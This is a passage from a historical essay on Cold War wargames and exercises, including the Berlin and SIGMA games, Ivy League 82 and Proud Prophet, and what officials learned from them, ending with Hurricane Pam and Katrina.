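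Control also decides what every other country does and adds accidents. It then gives each team a separate account of events, since the two governments would have different intelligence, and the teams write again. The game takes four rounds over two days. At the end, the teams exchange all their papers, judge separately where the crisis was heading, and discuss the game together. Players can therefore compare their written predictions about the other side with what it had actually been planning.

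### Berlin, September 1961

Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, sent his invitation to the game on 22 August 1961, nine days after East Germany closed the border in Berlin. His proposed participants included Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, former secretary of state Dean Acheson, Henry Kissinger, and Carl Kaysen, who finished his plan for a small first strike three days before the game began. Nitze worried that news of the game would do damage, so he gave the game a cover name, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

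The list shows only whom the organisers wanted to take part. The Hoover Institution's archive record, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, describes players from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department, who made four moves between 8 and 11 September. A second game followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. Between the two games, the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on the war plan.

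In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming there, says that Kissinger did play. By her account, the September game started with a domestic incident and led to some conventional fighting, but ended close to the status quo, with both sides thinking they had won.

Schelling, who devised the game, had expected escalation to be easy to produce. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH about his games of the early 1960s, he recalled that the first was meant to study what would happen at Strategic Air Command headquarters, because he and his colleagues assumed that a war over Europe would turn nuclear almost at once. Over many games, hardly anything ever happened there. Control fed the teams false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Players took care to keep American and Soviet soldiers from shooting at each other,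 and Red preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. Each side tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other.

Players learned some practical lessons, including that the speed of a response often mattered more than its size. A platoon might be enough to confront the Soviets within a day, but a response that took three days would require more than a company. Another game brought in British, French and German players to test an agreement on what the allies would do at each stage of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that its main effect had been to shift their argument from what to do next to which stage they were in, though they were still divided along the same lines. They probably would not have learned this by reading the agreement.

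Schelling gave two reasons for the players' caution. Senior American officials were too responsible to be reckless even in a game, and when they played the Soviet side, they assumed the Soviets were much the same. That assumption makes the games poor evidence of how Moscow would have acted. In his invitation, Nitze had told players that such a game could not predict outcomes or test policies, that a single one "could not prove much", and that they should agree not to take the course of events too seriously. He valued it as practice in inferring an enemy's intentions from his actions and in conveying one's own.

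Schneider goes further, saying that the players applied what they had learned directly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The best evidence is a remark made during the crisis by John McNaughton, a Pentagon official on Nitze's list, that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, quotes the remark and says the games were held a few months earlier at the request of Walt Rostow, then deputy national security adviser. Rostow left that post in late 1961, so McNaughton probably meant the Berlin games. He praised the games but did not say they had changed anyone's advice. He and his colleagues had also been through the real Berlin crisis, which could have taught them the same things about signals and delay.

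### Vietnam, 1964

The Joint Chiefs' staff ran a series of Vietnam games called SIGMA. After the first game, in 1962, the Red team said it had meant to win "even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. The organisers concluded that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time.

SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964), it had three teams of about 15 people and tested American strategies for an escalating war. Most players were working-level officials and officers. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), Bundy accepted an invitation and put an aide, Michael Forrestal, on one of the teams.

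SIGMA II-64, late that summer, drew a remarkably senior group:

- McGeorge Bundy, now Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser
- John McCone, the director of the CIA, and his deputy for intelligence, Ray Cline
- General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs
- General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force
- Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense
- John McNaughton and William Bundy, assistant secretaries of defense and state

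Kempster (1985) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Wheeler headed the team that played North Vietnam. The games suggested that bombing the North would fail and that the United States would get stuck in a long, costly war with serious political trouble at home.

In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed Marines at Da Nang. By the summer the Viet Cong had regained the initiative and were again mounting large attacks, according to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war (reproduced by Famous Trials). The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing and the landing. Those predictions are less impressive than the forecast of failure, because several players were close to the real planning and could make a good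 guess at its timetable.

Kempster, drawing on the official who ran the 1964 game, suggested that Johnson and other leaders might have avoided tragedy if they had not ignored its findings. The Hoover Institution finds little evidence that the games influenced policy and asks whether officials overlooked, dismissed or concealed their lessons.

Officials who had played the game can hardly have overlooked its results. Johnson had not played, so he may never have heard them properly, but his main advisers had played.

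They had reasonable grounds for dismissing it. The control team used its own judgement to decide how much a bombing raid would hurt North Vietnam and whether the leaders in Hanoi would give way, so an official who believed in bombing could say that the result was only the control team's opinion. War on the Rocks stresses that the SIGMA games reached similar results with different players, scenarios and designs. That makes a fluke unlikely. But the Joint Staff ran all of the games, and if its controllers shared an assumption about bombing, they could have produced the same answer every time.

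Another explanation fits the later record better. Bundy had already allowed for the possibility that bombing would fail, so a warning that it might could not have stopped him. On 7 February 1965 he recommended a policy of "sustained reprisal" against the North, telling Johnson that the odds of success could be anywhere between 25% and 75%. He thought it would be worth doing even if it failed, because it would weaken the charge that the United States had not done all it could. The game was about what bombing would do to North Vietnam, whereas Bundy's case rested heavily on the harm to the United States of being seen to lose without trying.

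So some of these officials may have learned from SIGMA to be less sure of the policy and still favoured it. To know whether Bundy did, we would need the odds he would have given before the game. The government may also have learned little new from the games, since some players already doubted the policy when they arrived. SIGMA's fame probably makes wargames seem better at forecasting than they are, because people seldom publicise a twenty-year-old wargame that got the future wrong.

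### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, the year of the two big SIGMA games, three men at RAND argued about crisis games in drafts they circulated by internal mail. Robert Levine attacked the games, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. Levine had taken part in RAND's games himself, and Averch and Lavin thank him along with other participants in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964). He later published the whole exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

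Levine worried first that the one path a game followed could later seem more probable to its players than the many paths nobody played, because they had lived through it. He also called the scenario "ersatz history", because somebody had made up its departures from the present, and the players "ersatz people", because an American official does not have the character or beliefs of the leader he represents. He thought the ideas a game produced would carry the biases of its made-up scenario and stand-in players. Finally, he expected people to use game results as evidence even when they were not valid evidence. He saw a substantial chance that a reader would mistake a game report for a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allowed that reading.

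Jones answered the complaint about history by writing that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment. Quarrels such as those between Arabs and Israelis, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still be going on in a few years, he wrote. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. Jones said he knew worse ways to decide which forces and weapons to buy, such as preparing to fight the last war again, though he did not claim that this one was perfect.

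Schelling offered a deeper defence of games, a word he reserved for exercises with at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which knows what the other is planning or everything it has decided. He argued that only this arrangement can produce real misunderstanding, bargaining, bluffing, intimidation and doubt about what the other side has already done. Neither one person nor a team working together can produce these, because people cannot misread a signal when they know what it was meant to convey. He compared the problem to a puzzle picture with a hidden face. The artist has to show the picture to someone else to learn how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and cannot stop seeing it.

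The best-known form of the argument came later, in Schelling's 1987 essay *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. Schelling wrote that a person, however rigorous his analysis, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

This is correct, though close to a truism. By itself it shows only that a planner needs other people to examine his plan, and he could get that by sending it to a hostile reader. The case for a game depends on the further point about secrecy, because a Red team, unlike that reader, sees only what Blue does and not the reasons behind it. One occurrence is enough to show that something can happen. The allied game exposed a flaw in the procedure by showing that governments could agree on stages and then disagree about which stage they were in. Showing this did not require knowing how often they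 would do so, or having the real ministers as players.

Levine is right about questions of how likely an outcome is or what a foreign government would do. One game provides very little evidence on these questions, and many games with the same sort of players may not provide much more. Schelling told WGBH he hoped the Berlin games showed that real escalation was hard to start. That is a claim about likelihood, and partly about the Soviets, whom Americans were playing. "Ersatz people" is a fair description of the problem. Schelling largely recognised this, and his firmer conclusion was about American officials.

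Levine was at best half right about how officials would treat the results. He expected them to believe games too readily, but the men who played SIGMA went ahead with a policy that had turned out badly in the game. A vivid game evidently does not overcome a strong commitment to a policy. The danger he described is probably greater when a game's results support what officials already want to do.

For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) questioned people who had played in the nine games held at MIT since 1958. Of 148 players, 82 replied, and nearly 70% of those said they had learned something. But Barringer and Whaley doubted that "learning" was quite the right word. They called it "sensitizing", meaning that players became more aware of things they already knew. What players got from a game also seemed to depend on their background.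 Academics, for example, rated games highest for teaching, while State Department officials rated them highest for planning policy.

Barringer and Whaley also tested whether playing a crisis fixes people's expectations about it. They took 14 situations from the earlier games and asked which American policy, and which outcome, was most likely. People who had played the relevant game gave much the same answers as people who had not. Barringer and Whaley concluded that games do not narrow a planner's imagination, which counts against Levine's argument. The result counts equally against the view that playing a crisis changes what people expect from it. It is weak evidence for either conclusion, because there were only about nine respondents for each game, the comparison group had played other games, and nobody had been asked the questions before playing.

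### Why the players would not use nuclear weapons

The most systematic use of these old records is by Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, who studied 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials and officers took part in many of them, and the players were strikingly unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Pauly searched the records, including the discussions after play, for the reasons they gave. Ludvik's review reports how many games contained each:

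| Reason | What players said | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | There was no military need | 9 |
| Reputation | Others would think badly of them | 8 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | It would set an example | 1 |

Some games contained several of these reasons. Deterrence was the only one in five games, and in SIGMA I-64 the only one was practicality.

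Ludvik takes the near absence of moral argument as a sign that few policymakers felt a taboo against nuclear weapons. Emery reads a similar silence at RAND differently, arguing that players made moral choices in a setting where moral language sounded unprofessional. The records are not enough to decide between these readings, because they show only the arguments officials were willing to make in front of colleagues. An official who found a nuclear strike repugnant may well have preferred to say that it would not work.

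Ludvik also thinks roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable. He points out that restraint is informative only if the scenario gave players some reason to use nuclear weapons. One of the games concerned a crisis in Poland, and NATO had not intervened when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, so restraint over Poland may need no special explanation. A game called DETEX is more informative because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as they could. The American players still did not see how using them would deter further attack.

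Most of the evidence suggests that players arrived with this reluctance rather than learning it from the games, which matters a good deal for the games' value. Pauly found that senior players were much more cautious than the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. If playing were enough to teach caution, the students should have acquired it too. Schelling also attributed the restraint to the kind of people who reached high office. The main evidence that the games taught caution comes from Davison's bold-talking colleagues at RAND, but they fit this account fairly well if they learned about themselves rather than about nuclear war, by discovering a caution they already had but had never needed to use.

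## The Reagan administration: the 1982 briefing, Ivy League and Proud Prophet

Soon after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, his officials began planning for a nuclear war that would continue after the first exchange of missiles. In March 1982, his secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, signed the resulting document, the secret 125-page Defense Guidance. Someone leaked its contents to Richard Halloran of the New York Times, who published them that May and retold the story in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008).

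Under the Defense Guidance, the armed forces had to deny the Soviet Union victory "at any level of conflict" and force it to end any war early, on terms that favoured the United States. They also had to always keep some nuclear weapons in reserve, so that the country would never come out of a nuclear war with none left while an enemy still threatened it.

Weinberger's officials reasoned much as Kissinger had, that a president should have options between surrender and suicide. Their critics thought such planning made nuclear war more likely. The policy was less new than the debate made it seem, because President Carter had already adopted a directive to plan for selective nuclear strikes as well as all-out retaliation.

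Pentagon officials disagreed about nuclear war. One senior engineering official told the Los Angeles Times that Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and three feet of earth. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Washington Post in 1982 that he saw little chance of a nuclear war being "limited or protracted". He told military writers that he wouldn't spend much money preparing for a protracted one. Reagan and Weinberger came to office knowing little about nuclear planning and relied on specialists such as Fred Iklé, the under secretary who supervised the drafting of the Defense Guidance. The two men probably had less fixed ideas than the specialists about how a nuclear war would go, which ought to have made them easier to teach.

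### The briefing of 26 February 1982

Reagan learned about the war plan in stages. Before his inauguration, General Jones discussed the nuclear forces with him and a Marine major explained the emergency procedures. The 1981 attempt on his life may have delayed the remaining briefings. Over three days that November, he flew in the airborne command post, heard more about the briefcase that holds the attack options, and took part in a simulated missile-attack conference at the Pentagon. These dates come from the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a collection of declassified papers.

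Reagan's aides still thought he knew too little. A large nuclear exercise, Ivy League 82, was due to begin on 1 March, and he had agreed to watch some of it. On 4 February Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who handled nuclear matters at the White House, wrote that a full briefing was "absolutely essential". William Clark, the new national security adviser, had the Pentagon brief him first, on 19 February. Clark liked the briefing and asked for an hour-long one for the president.

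An outline of that session survives. Reed was to begin with how a Soviet attack might come, as a surprise or after fighting in Poland, in Cuba or at sea. Without civil defence, a massive attack could kill 80 million Americans. Reagan would have around 25 minutes' warning of land-based missiles but only a few minutes' warning of submarine-launched ones. The United States would aim its weapons at the Soviet leadership, nuclear forces, conventional forces and industry.

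With forces at normal readiness, the outline gave Reagan three kinds of choice. He could order a major attack by hundreds of bombers and missiles, perhaps more than a thousand. He could launch missiles as soon as satellites detected a Soviet attack, before its warheads landed. He could also spare some countries or cities, perhaps including Moscow so that someone would be left to negotiate with. Smaller attacks were available only if the forces had time to prepare.

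Several of these choices did not really exist. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later explained that the planning staff in Nebraska had defined "city" in a way that meant an attack designed to spare cities would have obliterated them anyway. The planners treated launching under attack as a military matter, and it had become almost automatic, so the president had no real say in it. According to Miller, the Soviets could not have distinguished a supposedly limited American strike from a major one. In 2005 Burr dated genuinely limited options to roughly the time of this briefing, but the National Security Archive, drawing on Miller, puts them in the late 1980s.

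If the briefers followed the outline, they gave the president a false picture of his own powers. General Lemnitzer, by contrast, had warned Kennedy that the planners meant SIOP-62 to be carried out as a whole. The main strength of a war-plan briefing is that leaders learn facts about their own government from it, and this one probably failed to provide that. A briefing also gives no one a chance to discover that an option doesn't work by trying to use it.

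The outline does not mention the effects of nuclear explosions either. Planners were still counting mainly blast damage, so any estimate of Soviet deaths that Reagan heard was probably too low. The official log for 26 February shows that he went to the Situation Room at 2:11 p.m. for a "special briefing", but censors have removed the subject. It was very likely this briefing, though nobody outside the government knows how closely it followed the script.

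### Ivy League 82

The Joint Staff had begun planning Ivy League, a command post exercise, by early 1979, when Carter was president. It ran from 1 to 5 March 1982 together with two other secret exercises. Nine Lives was practice for moving the president's possible successors to scattered hiding places, and Rex 82 Alpha was practice for keeping the rest of the government running. William Rogers, Nixon's first secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, played the vice president.

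The scenario is still secret, but officials described it to the Wall Street Journal a few weeks after the exercise. American forces came under attack in South Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe. The Soviets used chemical weapons against them and a nuclear weapon against an American ship in the Atlantic. Rogers ordered the use of tactical nuclear weapons in response to the chemical attack. The hotline to Moscow failed. On the fourth day the Soviet Union attacked the United States with 5,000 megatons, and the strike on Washington killed Rogers in the White House. Helms took over and ordered a SIOP attack on the Soviet Union. By one account, which gives no source, the players applauded. The applause doesn't suggest that they were horrified, but they may only have been glad that the exercise was nearly over.

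The Joint Chiefs of Staff called Ivy League a "no fault exercise", meaning that the review afterwards would not second-guess the players' basic decisions. Nobody therefore had to defend answering chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The review concentrated on whether the plans and procedures were suitable, and the participants found plenty wrong with them:

- Iklé concluded that the government needed to prepare in advance for using the hotline and other channels to Moscow.
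- John McMahon of the CIA complained that staff had swamped the exercise president with intelligence reports that nobody had filtered.
- Another CIA official objected that, with bombers three hours from their targets, the command post had become preoccupied with how to reconstitute Congress.
- Richard Schweiker, the health secretary and one of the designated successors, had trouble understanding the SIOP briefing, although he had served on armed services committees in Congress.

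The last point is the most worrying, because an attack on Washington could have left a cabinet member like Schweiker in charge of the war plan. A CIA official sensibly concluded that most successors would need to learn a lot very quickly.

In September 1982 Reagan signed a directive on "Enduring Government Leadership", which included the Nine Lives idea of dispersing and hiding potential presidential successors. Of the policies that followed these exercises, it is the most closely connected to what the players had practised. But Nine Lives had begun under Carter, and by April 1981 the Joint Staff had noted the White House's growing interest in the 1980 run of Nine Lives. The 1982 exercise may only have refined a policy that was already being developed.

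### How Reagan reacted

Reagan joined the players in the Situation Room on 1 March. Reed recalled that the president saw a preview of the attack in which much of the country "turned into a sea of red". On 5 March Reagan phoned the players from his ranch and told them "we pray to God that we never have to use the procedures".

In his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, Reed wrote that Reagan had absorbed the briefings well and that the president's questions showed he was "working to understand the incredible consequences of a nuclear exchange". According to the National Security Archive, it is not known what Reagan thought of the briefing and the exercise.

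These statements are compatible, because Reed described Reagan's questions, not his conclusions. Reed's recollection is imperfect evidence even of the questions, because he had called for the briefing and stage-managed it, and he was writing more than twenty years later. He also remembered a second briefing on 27 February, which does not appear in the president's log, though the White House may have kept it off the record. Reagan's personal diary for 1 March mentions work on speeches but not the exercise. Nothing published about Reagan in 1982 is comparable to Haldeman's diary entry on Nixon's fright in 1969.

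The timing of Reagan's public statements is more suggestive. At a press conference that March, he said of nuclear war, "I don't believe there could be any winners". In April he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both statements came within two months of the briefing, so it could have prompted them. But Air & Space Forces Magazine describes them as a retreat under political pressure, after his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war had caused an outcry. Reagan had also already disliked nuclear weapons for years.

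On 20 May, twelve weeks after the briefing, Reagan signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". Even if the briefing disturbed him, he approved the policy his officials had been preparing before it. Weinberger would have seen no contradiction, because he argued that the United States had to be able to survive a long nuclear war to deter one. A president can also believe that nobody would win such a war and still want the capability. Reagan's words that spring therefore show a change of emphasis at most.

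### How Proud Prophet worked

Proud Prophet was a free-play wargame held in the summer of 1983. According to War Room, Thomas Schelling proposed the idea to Weinberger and General Jones in November 1981. He had suggested a similar exercise during Kennedy's presidency, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling wanted to test the existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, with the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs taking part in person.

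Weinberger agreed but wanted to keep his part secret. If the players knew he was involved, they might play differently, and a leak could alarm Moscow when tensions were already high. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who ran a small strategy group for Weinberger, therefore stood in for him. Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman. Weinberger and Vessey reportedly made the main decisions for their stand-ins.

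Preparations took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game on mobilising industry. The fighting phase began on 13 June 1983 and had 12 days of round-the-clock play spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part, from the armed forces and their reserves, the Joint Staff, the major commands, the CIA and the State Department. Schelling directed the control team. The Red team, which included intelligence analysts, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

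Blue used a modified but realistic version of the SIOP together with NATO's 1967 doctrine, which had three stages. The alliance would first try to stop an attack at the level the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would escalate deliberately, using nuclear weapons if necessary. The last stage was a general nuclear response against Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

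The game began when Red used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to identify the agent's source, then moved its forces into defensive positions along the whole West German border. When the Soviets and their Warsaw Pact allies attacked, NATO held them, though only just in the north. Red fired chemical weapons at NATO air bases to reduce the number of aircraft attacking its tanks.

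When Warsaw Pact troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red replied with nuclear strikes intended to stop reinforcements from reaching the battle. The front then stabilised, which might have been a chance to stop, but both sides went on to use longer-range weapons that wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe, with Poland among the worst hit. Each side explained its actions over the hotline, but neither believed the other. Both then fired strategic weapons at military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, and these strikes also damaged cities. The war spread to Hawaii, Alaska and America's allies in Asia.

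According to War Room, the continental United States and the European Soviet Union were still untouched at this point. That can't be quite right, since Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were in the European Soviet Union, but the Soviet heartland had presumably escaped. Weinberger then ordered the general nuclear response. According to Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who chronicled the game, half a billion people died in the first exchanges. At least as many more would have died later from radiation and starvation.

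### Who says so

Almost none of this story comes from records made at the time. Bracken published his account in *The Second Nuclear Age* in 2012, 29 years after the game. Karber gave his in an interview with the Polish scholar Albert Świdziński in 2022. The journalist William Langewiesche wrote about the game in the New York Times in 2024. War Room combines all three and often names the one it relies on.

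| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Schelling proposed the game in November 1981, and stand-ins hid Weinberger's and Vessey's part | War Room, which does not say which of the three it relies on |
| Weinberger and Vessey were lead players | Bracken, cited by the National Security Archive |
| The course of the war, from Bonn to the general nuclear response | Karber and Langewiesche |
| Half a billion dead in the first exchanges | Bracken |
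| Red did not accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes | Bracken |
| Red answered limited strikes with massive retaliation | Karber |
| Signals that one side thinks clear are hard for the other to understand "even in a game" | The after-action report, as War Room quotes it |

Langewiesche was not there, and if he relied on Karber, the two sources for the course of the war amount to one witness. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Getting A Message Out* (2024) notes that his article was part of a newspaper series meant to revive public concern about nuclear weapons. That gave him a reason to choose the most frightening version, though it doesn't make the article wrong.

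The after-action report should settle many of these questions, but the Defense Department released it without the chapter on the course of play or the findings and their "real world implications". The remaining text describes its conclusions as tentative. Readers therefore can't use it to check the order in which weapons were used, or whether Red's reply to the first nuclear shells was large or small. They also can't check the most famous figure, half a billion dead, which comes from Bracken.

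Neither War Room nor the National Security Archive cites the report as evidence that Weinberger played. Secrecy might explain this, since an arrangement to hide him from several hundred players could easily have kept him out of their report too. Bracken and Karber were both in a position to know, and neither had an obvious reason to invent his participation. Still, Karber is one of the two main witnesses that Weinberger was playing through him, and he was the one everyone saw playing the secretary of defense. It is impossible to tell how much Weinberger decided himself and how much he merely approved. This matters because giving the orders and seeing what followed would have been a very different experience from hearing about it in a summary.

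### What the players could have learned

Bracken and Karber both say that Americans had expected the Soviets to stop after a limited nuclear strike, and that the game showed that this expectation was wrong. Proud Prophet is best known for this lesson, which contradicts Kissinger's belief that the Soviets would look for excuses not to escalate.

The account of the game supports this lesson less well than one would expect. Red answered the first nuclear shells in kind, not with massive retaliation. Both sides then escalated, and Weinberger, playing Blue, ordered the general nuclear response. Karber may have meant a later Soviet strike, or the summary may have left something out. But the account as it stands shows an American secretary of defense following his own doctrine to its last stage at least as clearly as it shows Soviet officers refusing to stop.

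The Red team also consisted of Americans. Karber concluded that the American players' "mental models did not fit reality", but the reality in the game was other Americans' understanding of Soviet plans. That understanding may well have been correct, and the CIA had said much the same in 1974. The game gave Weinberger good reason to doubt his plans, because well-informed people playing the Soviets did not behave as the plans assumed, but it could not establish what the Soviet leadership would do.

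Blue's conduct is odd compared with earlier games. In Pauly's sample of American games up to 1972, players were strikingly unwilling to use nuclear weapons, and some of them were as senior as Vessey. The most likely explanation is that Proud Prophet was meant to test existing plans, so Blue's leaders carried them out. Their orders are therefore poor evidence of what Weinberger would have done in a real war, but better evidence about the plans, since people who did not want a general nuclear war reached one by following the doctrine they had been given.

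War Room also reports less dramatic lessons. Decision-makers did not have time to gather and analyse information, they misjudged each other's intentions, and they forgot that deterrence depends on what an opponent thinks. According to Bracken, Weinberger's main lesson was that the government was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". That lesson is easier to believe than the larger claims because it doesn't depend on how real Soviet leaders would behave, and it agrees with Iklé's complaint about the hotline after Ivy League.

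### Whether the game moderated policy

Bracken goes further and argues that the game chastened the administration and moderated how it talked and thought about nuclear war. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic ideas irresponsible or beyond the country's means, and that these ideas, including launching missiles on warning and using nuclear weapons early, were "immediately thrown out".

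The administration's rhetoric did become more moderate, but most of the change came before June 1983, so the game could not have started it. Reagan had said more than a year earlier that nuclear war could not be won. By late summer 1982 Weinberger was worried enough about his critics to write to 30 American and 40 foreign publications denying that the administration planned to wage a protracted nuclear war. He then began a long public argument with the historian Theodore Draper, which peaked in mid-1983, around the time of the game. He told Draper that nuclear war would be "an absolute catastrophe" with no winners, but insisted that his policy was in the mainstream of American thinking. Pentagon officials eventually stopped talking about winnable nuclear war, and the game may have helped to make that change last.

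The war plans fit Bracken's account less well. The National Security Archive reports that later in the 1980s Reagan acquired a real option to launch under attack, which until then had existed only on paper. This was an improvement in one respect, because it gave the president a decision that military planners had kept for themselves. But if Weinberger had thrown out launching on warning in 1983, one would expect the option to have disappeared.

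Weinberger also insisted on smaller nuclear options, which the planners finally produced in the late 1980s. This seems at odds with what he had just learned from the game, that limited strikes don't stay limited. He may have concluded that a president who has only enormous attacks available will end up ordering one. Or his demand may have had nothing to do with the game, since every administration since Nixon's had wanted smaller options and this one discovered that it didn't have them. Without a record of what Weinberger thought in the summer of 1983, his later conduct can support either explanation.

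NATO also did not replace the 1967 doctrine, which Blue had followed to disaster, until after the Cold War. It rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons again that autumn. The main weapons programmes continued too, and the MX missile, the B-1 bomber, the stealth bomber and the Trident D-5 missile all eventually entered service. Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany in November 1983. In 1987 Reagan agreed to remove the Pershings, but by then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to remove Soviet missiles in return.

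A Pentagon and CIA assessment of the nuclear balance, dated 14 November 1983, offers a more direct test because it dealt with the same problem that the game is supposed to have exposed. It admitted that American analysis had paid little attention to what the Soviets thought important, and had assumed that "Soviet assessments are similar to our own". The assessment had been in preparation for months and perhaps years, and the part published by the National Security Archive (2013) does not mention Proud Prophet. Either the game's lesson about misreading the Soviets had started to spread, or analysts were reaching it independently. In both cases, the government had recognised the mistake but had not corrected it more than three months after the game ended.

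Several people connected with the game also believed its main lesson before anyone played. General Jones had discussed the idea with Schelling in 1981, and in 1982 he told the Washington Post that it would be very hard to stop any nuclear exchange from escalating. Bracken sharply criticized planning for protracted nuclear war, and wrote that questions about how the weapons would really be used were "questions of irremediable insanity". This doesn't show that they rigged the result, but a chronicler who already held the common Washington view that limited nuclear war would get out of control was likely to find it confirmed.

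The best argument for Bracken's claim is that Weinberger was new to the subject, had spent a year defending a policy that specialists had written for him, and may have spent 12 days watching it fail under his own orders. He could easily have changed his mind in private while defending the same programmes in public. If Proud Prophet did change his mind, it was one of the more successful wargames ever played. But the only evidence for this is what Bracken and Karber remembered decades later about Weinberger's beliefs.

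### What else could have changed Reagan's mind

Reagan was noticeably more interested in talking to Moscow by early 1984, and writers often connect this to Proud Prophet. The game could only have influenced him if someone told him about it, and the National Security Archive says nobody knows when Weinberger briefed him on it, or even whether he did.

The oldest of several other explanations is that Reagan's feelings changed less than his policy. He had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, and he especially hated the thought of having to decide in a crisis whether to use them. Before he took office, some of his senior advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation at all if warned of Soviet missiles. These feelings explain why he might respond strongly to a film or a briefing, but not why he began to act on them in late 1983 rather than in 1981.

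Public pressure was growing at the same time. Lawyers, Guns & Money credits the 1980s demonstrations with strengthening both Reagan's and Gorbachev's desire to eliminate nuclear weapons. It offers no evidence from Reagan himself, though the 1982 outcry did affect what his officials were willing to say.

There is better evidence that a television film affected Reagan. On 10 October 1983, he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, which depicts the destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, in a nuclear war. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The diary is a private record that Reagan wrote at the time, and there is nothing comparable for Ivy League or Proud Prophet. Clinton was similarly alarmed by the novel *The Cobra Event*.

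On 18 November, Weinberger and Vessey took Reagan through the complete war plan in the Situation Room, and he called it a "most sobering" experience in his diary. He had now heard the plan at length at least twice. The second briefing may have affected him more because he had seen the film, or because the briefers had changed since playing Proud Prophet. This was an obvious occasion for Weinberger to pass on what the game had taught him, but Reagan's note of the briefing does not mention a game.

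The diary entry for that day also records a talk with George Shultz, the secretary of state, about opening new channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them, without going soft, that nobody intended to attack. He had probably heard reports of Soviet alarm during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise earlier that month. Robert McFarlane, then his national security adviser, recalled in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times during a trip to Asia that ended on 14 November.

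The film, the war-plan briefing and the reports from Moscow all came within six weeks, and any of them could have strengthened the effect of the others. But in his diary, Reagan linked his decision to talk most directly to Soviet fear. On 14 June 1984, according to the National Security Archive, he wrote that he still believed, with some reason, that the Soviets meant the United States harm, but that "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to explore this with them face to face. A month earlier, the CIA and other agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Reagan took seriously a possibility that his own intelligence agencies had largely dismissed, and he gave a letter from the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, as his reason.

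## Exercises checked by real events and exercises made to persuade, 2001 to 2023

The nuclear war that Proud Prophet depicted never happened, so nobody can say whether playing the game would have helped Weinberger's officials handle one. Real events do test emergency planners, because some of the hurricanes and epidemics they rehearse later happen, and investigators then publish what officials knew and did.

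### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004 FEMA paid for a five-day exercise in Baton Rouge about a fictional Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, winds reached 120 miles an hour and the storm surge flowed over the levees of New Orleans. The planners expected about 60,000 deaths. Local, state and federal officials together planned rescue, shelter and medical care. Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, flooded most of the city and killed well over 1,000 people.

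The findings had gone to the people who would need them, Louisiana's emergency managers and FEMA's staff. They had a draft plan by early 2005, but follow-up meetings were delayed, partly because FEMA was short of money for travel. When the storm came, rescuers took people to patches of high ground, as the plan proposed. But nobody had finished arranging how to move them on, and tens of thousands waited days for buses at the Superdome and the convention centre. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2006 that the government had only partly applied the lessons from Pam.

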